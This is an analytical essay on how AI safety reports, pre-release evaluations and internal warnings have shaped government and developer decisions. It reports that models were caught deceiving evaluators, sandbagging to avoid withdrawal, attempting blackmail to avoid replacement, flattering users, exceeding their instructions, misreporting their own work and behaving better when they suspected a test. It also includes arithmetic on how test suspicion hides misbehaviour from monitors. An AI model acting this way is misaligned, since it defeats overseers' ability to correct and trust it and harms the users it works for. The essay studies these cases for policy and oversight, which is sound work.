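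The most promising sign that the action plan may have influenced decisions comes from the bureau that commissioned it. By April 2024 the bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund was inviting applications for $2 million to protect AI developers from theft and leaks. The U.S. Department of State's call, *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, raises the same concern as Gladstone, that someone could steal an advanced model and use it to develop weapons. The fund asked applicants to bring experts together to agree on good security practices, then try them out at one developer outside the United States.

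This may be instrumental use, but the evidence is weak. The call's explanation of why the project was needed does not mention Gladstone. The call opened within eight weeks of the plan's delivery, so officials may well have been preparing it already. But Gladstone had given the bureau a survey of AI technologies and their risks in 2023, which could have influenced the call before the full plan arrived.

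The bureau also had advice from the State Department's International Security Advisory Board, which warned in a report published in November 2023 that AI "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development", according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023). That report is at least as likely a source for the fund's next call, the U.S. Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, which offered $4 million in late 2024 for work on AI that models molecules. The programme continued after a change of president and a reorganisation of the bureau. In June 2026 the fund was answering applicants' questions about a new call under the same title, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

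The department never told Time whether it had added AI to the risks it monitors. Judging by the grants, it did in practice. If Gladstone contributed to this, the report served the modest purpose for which the bureau ordered it, though its larger proposals were not adopted. That would fit the pattern in the US cities. A fund that already paid for projects on weapons risks could easily pay for a few on AI, whereas the full plan called for at least four new bodies.

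Gladstone also took its ideas to Congress, which had more authority. In June 2024, Gladstone AI (2024) announced a guide that drew on the plan, in which it asked legislators to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection. The company pointed out how closely its recommendations matched legislative proposals already in circulation. This was a sensible way to win support, but the match is weak evidence that the proposals came from Gladstone. Beall had left by then to start a political action committee that aimed to get an AI safety law passed by the end of 2024, but no such federal law followed.

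The clearest testimony to Gladstone's influence is about its briefings. Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, credited the company with preparing the department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT. That would be conceptual use, but it would have happened before Gladstone had written any of the plan, and the praise comes from the company's own press release.

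### An international report with no recommendations

The International AI Safety Report had many more governments behind it from the start. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say its mandate is to produce an evidence base for "critical decisions about general-purpose" AI, but they do not name the decisions. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Bengio's research institute in Montreal jointly provide its secretariat.

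The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Bengio led the 96 experts who worked on it, and it covered a broad range of subjects, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second edition, published in February 2026, was limited to "emerging risks" from the most capable models, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It left the broader subjects to others, including a new United Nations scientific panel, and added forecasts and scenarios that used research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute.

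Two shorter updates appeared between the editions. The first came out in October 2025, and a Chinese website reposted it as *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025). According to its foreword, AI changes too fast for a single yearly publication. A month later, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Specialists reviewed early drafts, and a combined draft then went to senior researchers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member of that panel, which gave only technical feedback. The writers had to consider each comment but decided for themselves what to change, so no government could remove a finding it disliked.

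The same arrangement means that no government has accepted the findings either. Like Gladstone's plan, the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow and gives them a chance to water down the text, but it makes it awkward for them to dispute the text afterwards.

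The International AI Safety Report has a rule against recommending policies, which responds to what it calls the evidence dilemma. AI is improving quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may already have suffered serious harm. The report tries to make the choice easier by setting out what researchers know and where the gaps are, but it leaves each government to decide how much evidence is enough.

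### How governments have used it

The report gets most official attention at summits. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the findings would inform discussions at the AI Impact Summit in India that month. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote forewords. Narayan called the report an essential tool for policymakers, and Vaishnaw wrote that it should help people shape national strategies. Vaishnaw highlighted model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of danger.

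These forewords show that the ministers' offices knew the material. They reach the third rung, reference, on Landry and colleagues' ladder. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026* also reaches that rung. It presents the findings to the public and names the Australian on the advisory panel. None of these texts records a government changing a policy because of the report.

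A place on a summit's programme also gives no control over its agenda. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts what two American vice presidents said at different AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris spoke of addressing the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity as a whole. At the Paris summit, only weeks after the first edition came out, JD Vance said the subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. No research from the intervening period would explain so complete a change, but the country had a new president.

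Any deeper influence of the International AI Safety Report would be unusually hard to trace because the report brings together existing research. An official who acts on one of its findings might have read it in the original study, a company's system card or a newspaper. The same people also work on several reports. Bommasani and Singer, who led the writing of California's expert report, were both in the writing group for the 2026 edition, so an idea that appears in both documents may have come from them rather than from one report influencing the other.

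The best evidence of conceptual use comes from the United Nations. On 1 July 2026 its new scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, published a preliminary report. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel told governments that they need scientific evidence to govern AI but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. This is nearly the same idea as the evidence dilemma. More countries are now hearing it from an official body, though Bengio's role in both projects means the panel did not arrive at it independently.

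### What a report gains and loses by not recommending anything

Because the International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, people who disagree about policy can work on it together. China and the United Kingdom both nominated members of its advisory panel. The senior advisers for 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI might cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of such warnings. If the writers had needed to agree on a policy question, such as whether governments should license frontier developers, this group probably could not have stayed together. Gladstone's action plan could take a position because only three authors had to agree, but it lost some readers as soon as they reached its proposal for a ban.

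But the United States, where most frontier developers are based, is not among the 29 countries that nominated panel members for 2026. Whatever the reason, avoiding policy recommendations was not enough to bring in the government with the most direct authority over those companies.

The International AI Safety Report can also affect policy through its choice of topics, even though it recommends no policies. It dropped copyright and bias to concentrate on emerging risks, which gave ministers a reason to spend more of a summit on biological weapons and less on discrimination. This choice was well grounded, since other groups cover the omitted subjects, but someone who thinks discrimination by AI is the more urgent problem could reasonably regard the new scope as a judgment about priorities.

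The International AI Safety Report summarizes evidence but gives no advice, and the main drawback is that nobody has to respond to it. When a report makes recommendations, a government can accept or reject them, and critics can later ask what it did. By contrast, a government can sincerely welcome a summary of the evidence and carry on as before, and nobody could accuse it of ignoring advice.

Gladstone's experience shows that recommendations alone aren't enough to change decisions. The company wrote dozens of pages of them and got a disclaimer and a reference to an existing executive order in response. Both the action plan and the International AI Safety Report lacked a body with authority, a decision to make and some duty to consider the findings.

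Climate research has had such a body. The IPCC also avoids telling governments which policies to choose, but when the United Nations set it up in 1988, its task included suggesting elements for a possible climate convention. Governments then negotiated that convention and met regularly to add to it. Bommasani notes that all six of the IPCC's full assessments have had close ties to international climate policy, including the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. These ties don't prove that the assessments caused the agreements, since concern about the climate lay behind both. But the negotiators had regular occasions to use the findings, and AI has no equivalent treaty process.

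### Would a standing consensus body do better?

Bommasani argues that AI policy lacks a step between research and decisions. Scientists produce evidence, and Bommasani thinks the International AI Safety Report gathers it better than any alternative. But a summary of the evidence mostly records existing agreement, and no established process brings AI researchers together to work out what they can agree on. Before the UN panel existed, Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, run such a process.

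The IPCC is again the model. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors to balance disciplines, regions and institutions. The authors meet repeatedly in working groups and try to reach agreement by argument instead of voting. Where they can't, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, describe the competing interpretations and attach the dissents, so readers can see how far the agreement extends.

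A permanent body would appeal to decision-makers because they would no longer have to choose between experts. A minister can now justify doing nothing about AI by finding a respected scientist who thinks the risks are remote, or justify strict rules by finding one who thinks they are imminent. That would be harder if a large and representative group had stated what most researchers believe. A permanent body would also publish on a schedule, so a legislature could plan a review of its rules around the next report.

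Bommasani argues that AI researchers can help governments despite their disagreements, because agreement on narrower questions, such as which safeguards are technically feasible, would help governments decide what to try first. AI companies help fund NeurIPS and send many of its participants, so a consensus formed there could favor their interests. Bommasani believes conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. Such rules might work for individual authors, but it would be harder to correct for a field in which so many of the experts work for these companies.

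Slowness is the more serious problem. The IPCC produces a full assessment roughly every five years. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. If the length of those tasks merely tripled each year, it would grow more than 240-fold in one IPCC cycle. Policymakers could learn little about the last year's models from a consensus about the first year's. Bommasani concedes that consensus often emerges slowly, but thinks the answer is to pursue it more aggressively, because governments will otherwise make important policy without scientists.

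That reply works for questions whose answers last. Researchers could usefully agree on how to test a safeguard, or on what evidence should count against a developer's claim that a model is safe, and their agreement might hold for several generations of models. The reply works less well for the question of how dangerous the newest model is. Seeking consensus on that question runs into the evidence dilemma, because experts who wait until they agree are also waiting for evidence that may come too late.

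Scientific bodies have begun to deal with this by issuing statements between their main reports. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken through safeguards in a security test, the UN panel issued a warning within months of its preliminary report, according to International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). Two days after that article appeared, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* urged the Council to act, which went further than the International AI Safety Report's rules would allow. Bengio spoke for himself, not for the report's other contributors. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member state, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each veto them.

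## Outside tests before a model's release

A test before a model's release comes when there is a particular decision to make, unlike Gladstone's plan and the International AI Safety Report, which arrived when no government had one to make. The testers also report to the people who built the model, so if commissioned safety research changes decisions anywhere, it should do so here.

A finding from such a test normally goes through six steps, and it can stall at any of them:

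| Step | What happens | How a finding can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer lets an evaluator use the model, often an unfinished version | The developer refuses or allows too little |
| Test | The evaluator looks for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or weak safeguards | Time runs out before anyone finds the problem |
| Private report | The evaluator sends the results to the developer | The report goes to people who cannot act on it |
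| Fix | Engineers retrain the model or change its safeguards | The company disputes the finding or dislikes the cost |
| Retest | Someone repeats the test on the repaired version | Nobody does, or the developer substitutes its own test |
| System card | The developer publishes the finding and its response | The developer leaves it out or publishes late |

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, to test an early snapshot (a copy of the model from partway through its training). Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) that it wanted to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment.

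Apollo tested whether the model would deceive or sabotage the people in charge of it. In most tests, Apollo used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) to tell the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". It then put the model in an invented situation where deception would help it reach that goal. Apollo looked at whether the model used deception, how it did so, and whether it admitted what it had done when asked.

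The snapshot deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception under questioning. In some runs it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading malware. It could also underperform on purpose when it learned that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it. Apollo did not think these attempts would have worked in practice, or that the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming. But Apollo found the rate of deception so high that it wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

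Anthropic mostly agreed with the findings, which matched what its own staff had seen in the same snapshot. It had reservations about what they meant, because none of Apollo's tests used the sort of system prompt an ordinary customer would write, and details such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." made the scenarios artificial. Anthropic thought the main cause was the snapshot's broader tendency to obey harmful system prompts far too readily. But it called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning".

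While investigating that fault, Anthropic found it had accidentally left out the only dataset with harmful system prompts from fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. It restored the data and made several other changes, because it didn't think the omission was the whole explanation. The changes seem to have corrected the broader fault. In one of Anthropic's own tests, a system prompt asked the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

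The weak point is that Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the model it released. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, Anthropic believed the final model would behave roughly like others already on the market. That may well be right, but Anthropic was judging its own fix with different tests. Some of its other results were less reassuring. In one scenario, the model learned from emails that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. The final model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values, and Anthropic noted that it did so more often than earlier models. The scenario left the model no option except blackmail or accepting its replacement, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, it is a reason to want Apollo to repeat its tests on the final model. Apollo had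 already built them, so repeating them would mainly have taken time, which a company is short of just before a launch.

Anthropic followed Apollo's advice in the literal sense that it did not release the early snapshot Apollo had warned about. But companies rarely intend to sell an early snapshot, and Anthropic would have kept training this one anyway. Its own staff had seen much the same behaviour, so they would probably have looked for the cause without Apollo. The report may have added urgency, or confidence that the problem was real. If so, it contributed to the fix, which is a modest kind of instrumental use. There is no public evidence that the report changed whether or when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

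Anthropic's safety framework also gave the company little basis for acting on Apollo's advice. The framework required tests of whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and of its autonomous capabilities. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer used the results to decide which safeguards a model needed. They launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because they could not rule out that it would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The framework did not require tests for a tendency to deceive. Anthropic assessed such tendencies in a first pilot, and no result automatically required a safeguard or a delay.

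Anthropic published Apollo's summary in the system card, including the advice against deployment. Fortune (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing system cards. The disclosure helps Anthropic's reputation for candour, but without it outsiders could not ask about the missing retest.

### Faults the US and UK institutes reported

The second set of events involved two government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with developers, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the work began with consultations and grew into continuing tests at several stages of a model's development. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with the two bodies on 12 September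 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the clearest example of a quick repair. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and found two security faults that were new to OpenAI. A demonstration attack using them got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed both faults within one business day.

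AISI worked on a different kind of fault, gaps in the safeguards meant to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. It had been attacking these safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 roughly weekly since May, before OpenAI launched either product, using tools the public does not have. Ongoing testing like this makes it much easier to retest after a fix than a single commissioned study does, because the testers are still working when the fix is ready.

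OpenAI and Anthropic both credited the institutes by name. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that the companies had described "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations". OpenAI's fix to ChatGPT Agent is therefore the kind of specific, public and attributed response that Casper and colleagues found for only 14% of significant-risk findings.

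The companies and the institutes both had reason to report success, the companies to show that voluntary cooperation works and the institutes to show that they are useful. NIST and AISI both referred readers to the companies' posts for details, so their statements are not really independent confirmation. However, CAISI knew what it had reported and could have objected to a false account.

The argument for instrumental use is stronger here than in Apollo's case. Anthropic already knew much of what Apollo told it, but OpenAI didn't know about the two faults. Without being told, OpenAI might have found them later, or an attacker might have found them first, but OpenAI would hardly have fixed them that day.

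### Where findings have stalled

Outside testers first need access to the model, and a developer that gives it voluntarily can also withhold it. In 2026 AISI tested unreleased snapshots of two Claude models to see whether they would sabotage AI safety research, similar to what Apollo had done a year earlier. Then Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had for the first time left AISI out of testing before a release. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before it came out. Withholding access does more damage than rejecting a recommendation, because it leaves no finding for anyone to ask about.

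Evaluators who do get access may not have it for long. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an early account of its methods, AISI described three levels of testing. The lightest used automated tests that took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. The next level, in which people devise new attacks, took one to two weeks, and the most thorough took several weeks. At that pace, less than a week allows only the lightest tests, which AISI considered too inaccurate for firm conclusions. AISI may have become faster since then, but the models have also become more complicated to test.

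Evaluators can cause delays themselves. During one of AISI's cyberattack tests in 2026, AI agents with internet access acted against real people who were not involved in the test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer preparing a launch during the pause could not have had AISI run those tests, even if the developer wanted them.

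A finding's wording and timing can both change between the private report and the system card. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 without payment and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR's observations dated from 23 September and became public on 9 November. The seven-week delay did not matter for Anthropic's decision, because it had the findings well before the launch. But by the time outsiders could read them, METR had published a newer assessment that drew on much more internal information, and had told readers to rely on that one.

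Retests are also skipped or left incomplete for ordinary reasons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without repeating Apollo's tests. A year later, OpenAI announced a fix for GPT-5.5, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Both developers acted on the findings and made repairs, but no outside test properly checked either repair.

### Why a fixable fault is an easy case

The report of faults in ChatGPT Agent met nearly every condition that predicts uptake. It went to a team that could make the repair, so nobody had to persuade the chief executive. Technology companies regularly receive reports of security faults and fix them, so the work fitted an existing routine, like the yearly letters that US cities were willing to improve. The result was also hard to dispute, because it is clear whether an attack gets past the protections.

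Most of all, the fix was in OpenAI's interest. Customers will not trust a product with their accounts if a stranger can take it over, and a day of engineering is little work by comparison. A company can also act more easily on a fault reported before launch, because no customer has been harmed and it has nothing embarrassing to explain. OpenAI could make the repair without moving a launch date.

A finding that calls for delay or cancellation differs in almost all these respects. The engineers who understand it cannot make the decision themselves, so it goes to executives, who will weigh the finding against the commercial cost of waiting. The evidence is also usually easier to contest. Anthropic could reasonably object that Apollo's scenarios were artificial, and there is no agreed rate of deception below which a model is fit to sell. A company that delays a launch because its model is deceptive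 may not know when to end the delay, whereas a security team knows when it has fixed a vulnerability.

Apollo's advice sounded like a finding of this second kind, and would have become one if retraining had failed. Anthropic would then have had to choose between postponing an important product and releasing it against the explicit advice of the evaluator it had hired. More training appeared to solve the problem, so Anthropic never faced that choice. Developers have occasionally held back a launch over safety concerns, but not in either of these cases.

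The public is also most likely to hear about the easy cases, because a company will gladly announce that it fixed a fault in a day but has little reason to announce that it went ahead despite a warning. The 2025 accounts are good evidence that outside testers can get faults fixed, but much weaker evidence of what happens when the testers' advice is hard to follow.

### Models that suspect a test

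All of this depends on a model behaving in a test as it would in use, which was much less safe to assume by late 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, reports that in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. In 2025, Anthropic searched 414 audit transcripts of Claude Opus 4 for signs of such awareness and found 5. The two figures don't give a growth rate, because they come from different tests and measure somewhat different things, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

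A model that wonders whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. Anthropic has tried to measure more directly whether awareness of a test shaped a particular choice, by looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

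One small experiment suggests that a model may cheat much less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days with a single task and called it very tentative.

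Some simple arithmetic shows why this weakens a reassuring result. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r when it does not suspect a test. It suspects one in a share a of the runs, and in those runs it misbehaves only k times as often. The tester will then observe a rate of

r × [(1 − a) + a × k].

Take a true rate of 10% and, as an upper limit, assume that the model suspects a test in all of the 96% of runs in which it considers the possibility:

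| Effect of suspicion | k | Rate the tester observes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| As large as in peralice's experiment | 7/34, or about 0.21 | 2.4% |
| The model never misbehaves when it suspects a test | 0 | 0.4% |

A tester who sees misbehaviour in 0.4% of runs cannot tell a model that rarely misbehaves from one that misbehaves in a tenth of real cases and hides it well. Running more tests of the same kind does not help much. If a tester sees no misbehaviour in 500 runs, the standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.6%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of those runs, only the other 20 reliably show how it acts when it thinks nobody is checking, and 20 clean runs can only put the rate below about 14% at the same confidence level.

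Bad results are more reliable evidence than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the incident that had led AISI to pause its cyber tests. In simulated repeats of the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

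The possibility that a model suspects a test affects the two cases from 2025 differently. A security fault like the ones CAISI found is real either way, since the demonstration shows that the attack works. Test suspicion would only slightly weaken Apollo's warning about the early snapshot, because that was also a bad result. Anthropic's later assurance that the final model behaved like its predecessors is more vulnerable, because it came from simulated scenarios in which the model behaved well. That argument was reasonable in 2025, with 5 suspicious transcripts out of 414, but the same argument for Mythos 5.2 would need evidence about k.

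Developers can look for that evidence outside formal tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) described combining fixed tests, simulated deployment, and monitoring of models during training and internal use. An outside evaluator with a few days of access to a nearly finished model can do little of this, so developers increasingly hold the most informative evidence. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

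## Internal warnings and release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers hold the most informative evidence about their models, so warnings from their own staff should be more likely than outsiders' warnings to change a release. Staff can study a model for months and speak directly to the people who approve it, but they also depend on those people for their jobs. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update despite some testers' doubts, then withdrew it within days. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a new model, saying it was not yet safe enough.

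### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, fed their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of how this happened. In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers and scores them with several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. It then adjusts the model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI thinks this signal and other changes,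 each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before the full launch. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Only the hands-on testing, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", raised doubts. Experienced staff spend time talking to each new model, and some of them worried about the change in tone and style, while some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

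OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update, and it launched because users in the A/B test had responded well. In its account, OpenAI wrote "we decided" without naming the person or committee responsible, and admitted that launching was "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test override the vibe checks.

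The A/B test was a particularly bad reason to overrule the testers' doubts. OpenAI's A/B tests measure things like thumbs-up ratings and which of two answers people prefer, and the update had trained the model partly on those same ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in such a test because of the flattery.

On the other hand, the warning was vague. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the hands-on testers explicitly reported it, and a company that held back every update that felt odd to someone would release very few. OpenAI also had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. US cities had much the same problem with nudges, and rarely adopted a good one unless they already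 had a letter to put it in.

OpenAI did not change its mind in response to its testers' reactions, but it did in response to users'. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see from early feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The decision was easy to reverse because the old version still worked.

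OpenAI then announced new rules for launches:

- It would treat behaviour problems, including deception and hallucination, as reasons to block a launch. Indirect measurements or testers' impressions could be enough, even if the A/B tests looked good.
- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
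- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The rule on deception mattered most for later events. OpenAI wrote that it had previously used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It went ahead with the April release despite the testers' doubts. The public failure that followed led OpenAI to promise that such doubts could block the next release.

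### OpenAI slows one model and cancels another

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a new model, GPT-6 Astra. After internal evaluations, the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, a model with Critical cyber capabilities can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

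By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. Two days later, and 27 days after announcing the slowdown, the company released the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got its most powerful cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

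OpenAI planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. People expected it to be much better at completing tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said OpenAI cancelled it because the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking with the user (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The evidence came from internal tests of whether the model stayed within authorised limits and accurately reported what it had done (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*).

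These two faults are worse together. If an agent with access to a user's files does things the user never approved and then gives a false account of them, the user has little chance of noticing in time to stop it.

The Preparedness Framework's cyber threshold did not decide this case, since OpenAI had just released a model at the Critical level with extra safeguards. The closest thing to a rule was OpenAI's promise of May 2025 to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. That promise covered cases like GPT-6.1, which suggests that OpenAI learned something lasting from GPT-4o. But there is no public evidence that anyone invoked the promise, or of how much deception would have been acceptable. Jain explained the decision, but it is unclear who made it. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the hold in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI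 has halted roll out*, but said there needed to be a way to find out how companies make such decisions.

OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra instead of repairing GPT-6.1, the model on hold, and launching it under that name. It published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card's findings. GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

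Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The system card compares GPT-6.2 with the older GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be much more honest than GPT-6.1. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's results on the same tests to tell whether OpenAI had fixed the fault or accepted more of it. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of suspecting it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, which makes its good results less reassuring. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

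### Anthropic drops a pledge, then delays a model

Anthropic's safety framework, first published in 2023, used to commit the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, even if its competitors carried on. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026.

There is a serious argument for removing the unilateral part of the promise to pause. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful developer loses its influence over how the industry behaves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still held a similar view in November. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei suggested that Anthropic would not stand alone while competitors passed it. But a promise to pause matters most when it is hardest to keep, which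 is when competitors carry on. Without the unilateral part, the promise no longer covers that situation.

In August, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. A few days later, OpenAI said it was pausing some of its work, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would slow down too, delaying the public release of its latest model by six weeks and limiting its employees' use of it. He wrote that without better safeguards, the model was more likely to help criminals or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking.

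Amodei said that Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests and answers, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. He also said Anthropic wanted more testing and stronger monitoring before its own staff used a frontier model freely. Limiting internal use matters because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it, as that summer's escapes from test environments had shown.

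Six weeks from the announcement is 11 January 2027. Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This sets a date for the next decision, but the decision depends on whether the leaders themselves are satisfied. Johnson reports no test score that forced the delay or would end it.

The evidence and rules differed considerably across the four decisions:

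| Decision | What came before it | Rule | What ended the hold, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' doubts, but good automated and A/B tests | None that made sycophancy a reason to block a launch | There was no hold; OpenAI withdrew the update after users' feedback |
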